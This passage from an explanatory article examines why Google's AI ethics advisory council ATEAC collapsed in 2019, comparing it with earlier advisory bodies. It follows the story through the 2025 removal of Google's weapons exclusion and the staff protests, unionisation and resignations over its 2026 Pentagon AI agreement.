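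The phrase "the current environment" could refer to the staff letter, Acquisti's departure, the pressure on the remaining members or American politics in general. Google did not say whether it regretted any appointment, or why it closed the whole council when the letter's signatories had asked it to remove one person. The organisers claimed the closure as a victory, and James saw it as a surrender to them. Google's statement does not directly confirm either reading. It does not name James or Gibbens, so it is also unclear whether the objections to Gibbens played any part in the decision.

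## Explanations of the failure and what Google did afterwards

Google's closing statement explained very little, and others soon offered their own explanations. Some blamed the choice of members, and others blamed the council's lack of power. Reporters suspected political aims, James blamed intolerance, and Bryson blamed Google for not standing by its decision. The employees' protest against James and Google's decision to close the whole council need separate explanations, because the employees had asked Google only to remove her.

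### The choice of members

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that choosing the first members badly can threaten a board's survival. They give the example of Google, which they say appointed two controversial members, leading to internal petitions to remove them and contributing to the failure. They are right about James, but no petition against Gibbens has come to light. Piper made the same claim about Gibbens in Vox.

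One proposed remedy is a formation committee, a group with enough time and expertise to pick a board's first members. Meta used one for its Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram. When MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong at Google, Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, similarly suggested that the company change the people who put such groups together. She also called it "a huge mistake" not to tell members whom they would be working with.

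A committee might still have missed the posts that caused the most anger. Democrats introduced the Equality Act less than two weeks before Google announced the council, so James probably wrote about the bill after Google had invited her. But the Heritage Foundation's positions were public, and anyone who looked them up could have predicted trouble.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, complained that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Bryson saw no need for a panel of ethicists. Their disagreement concerns the quality of the council's advice. The employees who signed the letter did not ask for more philosophers, and adding some would not have resolved their objection to James.

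Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish their selection criteria so that the public could judge whether a board was "a moral compass or just another rubber stamp". Publishing them would have helped people who were puzzled by the list of names, but it probably would not have satisfied the organisers of the letter, who had already rejected the "diversity of thought" defence.

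The choice of members explains the protest well, since there would have been no letter without James. It is a poor explanation of why Google closed the council, because Google could have replaced one or two members and gone ahead with the first meeting.

### The council's lack of power

Several of the magazine's experts thought the council would have achieved little even if it had survived. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings in a year could influence products that engineers revise continually. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted a body with the "authority to say no to projects". Google had not given the council that authority, and in its announcement it did not commit even to responding to the council's advice.

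Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business called Google's council ethics washing, which he described to O'Brien and Lerman as using ethics "as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Project Maven, told them that companies with powerless boards seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought such efforts were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but said the test would be what companies did with the advice.

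Bryson told the same reporters that companies like Google worry about liability and want to be able to show that they tried to build their products properly. This motive is somewhere between publicity and conscience, and it gives a company some reason to listen to advisers, since it would look worse if it had ignored a warning.

The charge of ethics washing is about motives, and the evidence on Google's motives is mixed. The lack of any commitment to act on advice counts in favour of the charge. The plan to spend a whole day on an unfinished facial recognition policy counts against it. So does the choice of James, because a company that wanted only good publicity would presumably have picked eight people nobody objected to. (Unless the publicity was meant for conservatives, which is a different explanation.)

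The council's lack of power seems unlikely to have brought it down in nine days, whatever Google's motives were. Google's own history is a useful way to test that explanation.

### The council of 2014

The council Google set up in 2014 to advise it on the "right to be forgotten" was at least as weak as ATEAC. Google chose the members, who included two of its own executives. Among the eight outsiders were Floridi, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister. The outsiders said they received only expenses and had signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement with Google, according to a Next Web report reproduced in Price's *Google's Advisory Committee Says No to Global Right to be Forgotten* (2015). Santa Clara University noted at the time that critics complained Google had also screened the speakers at the council's public meetings.

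This council finished its work. Its members held seven consultations around Europe between September and November 2014, according to HuffPost UK, and Google published their report on 5 February 2015. They proposed criteria for judging requests, such as the requester's role in public life. SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) stressed that the report had "no legal standing at all".

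On the most disputed question, the council advised Google to remove links only from the European versions of its search engine, as Google was already doing. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this contradicted guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, which represented Europe's data protection regulators. But Constellation Research's *The Google Advisory Council* noted with some surprise that five of the eight outside members wrote dissenting opinions. Härting (2015), in *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on “Right to be Forgotten”*, names Floridi as one of the three who did not.

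So an advisory body may still meet, argue and publish even if Google picks its members and can ignore its advice. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, is a second example. It had two official meetings a year, half as many as Google planned for ATEAC, and lasted three years. According to Schuett and colleagues, nine of its eleven members then resigned because Axon had announced Taser drones for schools without consulting them.

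The comparison with 2014 is imperfect. Google's reason for seeking advice was clear then, because a court had just given it a new duty, and its employees had not yet forced it out of a Pentagon contract. Even so, ATEAC's weak design better supports a prediction that it would have changed little than an explanation of why it collapsed. The 2014 council gives that prediction some support, since it endorsed what Google was already doing on its biggest question, although its members may have agreed with Google.

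ATEAC's weak design made it easy to close. Schuett and colleagues describe how Meta put its Oversight Board under a separate trust and company, so that members have contracts with that company and not with Meta. ATEAC had no such structure, so Google could end it with a short statement.

### Political aims

On 1 April 2019 MIT Technology Review suggested that the appointments of James and Gibbens "may in fact have been designed to appease Google's right-wing critics". It noted that Sundar Pichai had met President Trump around the time of the announcement. After the meeting, Trump tweeted that Pichai had said he was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military", and that they had discussed "political fairness".

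The meeting took place, but the magazine inferred its connection with the council, as its use of "may" shows. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Google had promised an outside group months earlier and must have invited the members before announcing them. Google may still have had the same critics in mind on both occasions.

Bloomberg wrote that the council was meant to help Google "appease critics while still pursuing lucrative cloud computing deals", and that Google might lose military cloud contracts because of the council's troubles. It cited no source for either claim. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that Google had already dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018, so Bloomberg must have meant other contracts, which it did not name. It is also unclear how Gibbens, who ran a small drone company, would have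 helped Google win them.

The best evidence of a political aim is Bryson's launch-day remark about convincing audiences such as the Republican Party, because she was reporting what people at Google had told her. Politics therefore probably played some part in the choice of James. The only basis for suspecting a political aim in the choice of Gibbens is the general idea that a company accused of disloyalty to the armed forces might want a veteran among its advisers.

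Google might also have closed the whole council for political reasons. Removing only James, the council's one prominent conservative, would have confirmed many Republicans' belief that the company was biased against conservatives. Closing the council let Google avoid naming her. This is a guess about Google's reasoning. If it is correct, the tactic failed with James, who accused the company of surrendering to a mob.

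### Intolerance, or a failure to defend the choice

James said she was opposed because Google's employees would not tolerate a conservative. The employees who organised the letter against her did want her off the council before she had attended a meeting, but their objection was narrower than she claimed and mostly concerned her views on transgender people. Their letter did not mention Gibbens, although thousands of their colleagues had protested against the kind of military work in her background. If the organisers could not tolerate any disagreement, they would have had good reason to name Gibbens too.

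Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, told MIT Technology Review that "ethics" can mean the daily work of finding and reducing harms, such as testing a system for bias, or a judgement about how to order society justly. Companies are comfortable with the daily work, he said, and "terrified" of the larger judgement. This distinction may help explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. Bryson was looking forward to a day of practical work on reducing harms, while the organisers thought that Google had already made a judgement about what is just by giving James a seat.

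Bryson's complaint that Google neither defended its decision nor corrected it fits the closure better than any other explanation. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, thought much less of the council than she did, but he also found it shameful that Google shut it down "rather than dedicate energy to dealing with the consequences". The public record supports them, since Google left reporters' questions about James unanswered during the protest and offered no argument in its final statement.

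Belfield's account of staff activism in AI may help explain why so large a company gave way to about 2,500 signatures, although he discusses Maven and not the council. He attributes the activism's successes to a shared culture and to a shortage of people with the right skills, which made staff hard to replace. He cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the same point a month after the council closed, when he said that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

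Within a year, Google had lost the argument over Maven and faced a mass walkout over sexual harassment. The council was unpaid and had not yet met, so Google lost little by dissolving it. Protesters would have found it much harder to make Google drop a profitable product in four days.

### What Bryson thought was lost

Bryson thought the council's collapse did more harm than it appeared to. She argued that technology companies cannot wait for legislators and must act on what they learn about their own products as soon as they learn it. In her view, Google's internal policy on facial recognition was therefore part of protecting everyone's privacy. She had expected the council's members to test the draft policy well and thought they "might possibly even have gotten a consensus to act on". After the collapse, Google presumably kept a policy that no such group had tested.

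The council could have been a safeguard beyond employee protest, and some employees had already seen the need for one. In 2018, two employees circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China wrote that organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions", as Belfield records.

The council's contribution would have been modest, because Google had written the draft policy, chosen the critics and kept the right to ignore them. Members of the 2014 council could publish their dissents in its report, whereas Google had promised only a summary of ATEAC's discussions. Bryson argues convincingly that Google lost a day of informed criticism on a subject that worried its own staff. Nobody outside the company can know whether Google would have used that criticism to improve the policy.

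### Whittaker's claim and outside advice after 2019

Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington had advised Google to "look inward" and give more power to employees who organised on behalf of vulnerable groups. On 22 April 2019, two well-known organisers accused the company of punishing them for organising. One was Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who had helped organise the 2018 walkout. In an internal letter obtained for *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019), she wrote that her role had come under threat after Google said it would disband the council. She wrote that she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at the institute, if she wanted to stay.

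Google replied that it often reassigns and reorganises staff, and that "there has been no retaliation here". The timing makes Whittaker's suspicion understandable but does not prove Google's motive. Kowitt does not report that Whittaker organised the letter against James, so if Google did retaliate, it may have been for the walkout.

Google had promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it does not seem to have appointed another general council of outsiders. In its current *AI Principles*, Google says it will collaborate with researchers and engage with governments and civil society, but it does not commit itself to any particular body. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes methods for managing risk that follow a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Google (2026) wrote that its "world-class human experts" provided the critical oversight of its most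 advanced systems.

DeepMind also has an Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the company's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Schuett and colleagues treat the committee as an internal body. They note that internal bodies can get information more easily than external ones but find it harder to oppose management, which can also disband them.

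### From the weapons exclusion to the Pentagon contract

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its AI Principles titled "AI applications we will not pursue", which had listed weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Google also dropped its promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and did not mention the old promises, according to an AFP report carried by Fortune (2025).

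Under the revised Principles, Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Principles no longer rule out weapons, though they don't automatically permit them. Since 2025, employees who object to a contract have therefore had to argue that Google weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, usually without seeing the contract, whereas in 2019 they could cite an explicit ban.

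Relations with protesting staff had already hardened. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. According to Jackson (2025), in *I've Worked at Google for Decades. I'm Sickened by What It's Doing*, Google fired 50 people, including many who had not taken part directly. Jackson, who works at Google and organises against the contract, calls the firings illegal. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, quotes Google as saying that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads".

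In late April 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google's agreement lets the military use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". It also says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

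Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

Hundreds of employees had tried to stop the deal by signing a letter to Pichai against all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. More than twice as many Googlers had signed against James in four days, although the contract had far greater consequences than a seat on an advisory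 council.

Belfield had warned in 2020 that staff would lose influence if skilled people became easier to replace or the community less united. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, gave Fortune a similar explanation. She said that layoffs had weakened employees, and that Google had made organising harder after Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said some staff hadn't heard of the letter because Google had never clearly told them about the deal.

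The protesters turned to other methods. On 5 May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, a step that would create the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon work (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over the military contracts with the United States and Israel. She said she could not keep working for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several tech workers, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign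 In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 Breese reported that Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. By that date Google had shown no sign of giving up the Pentagon contract or restoring the weapons exclusion.
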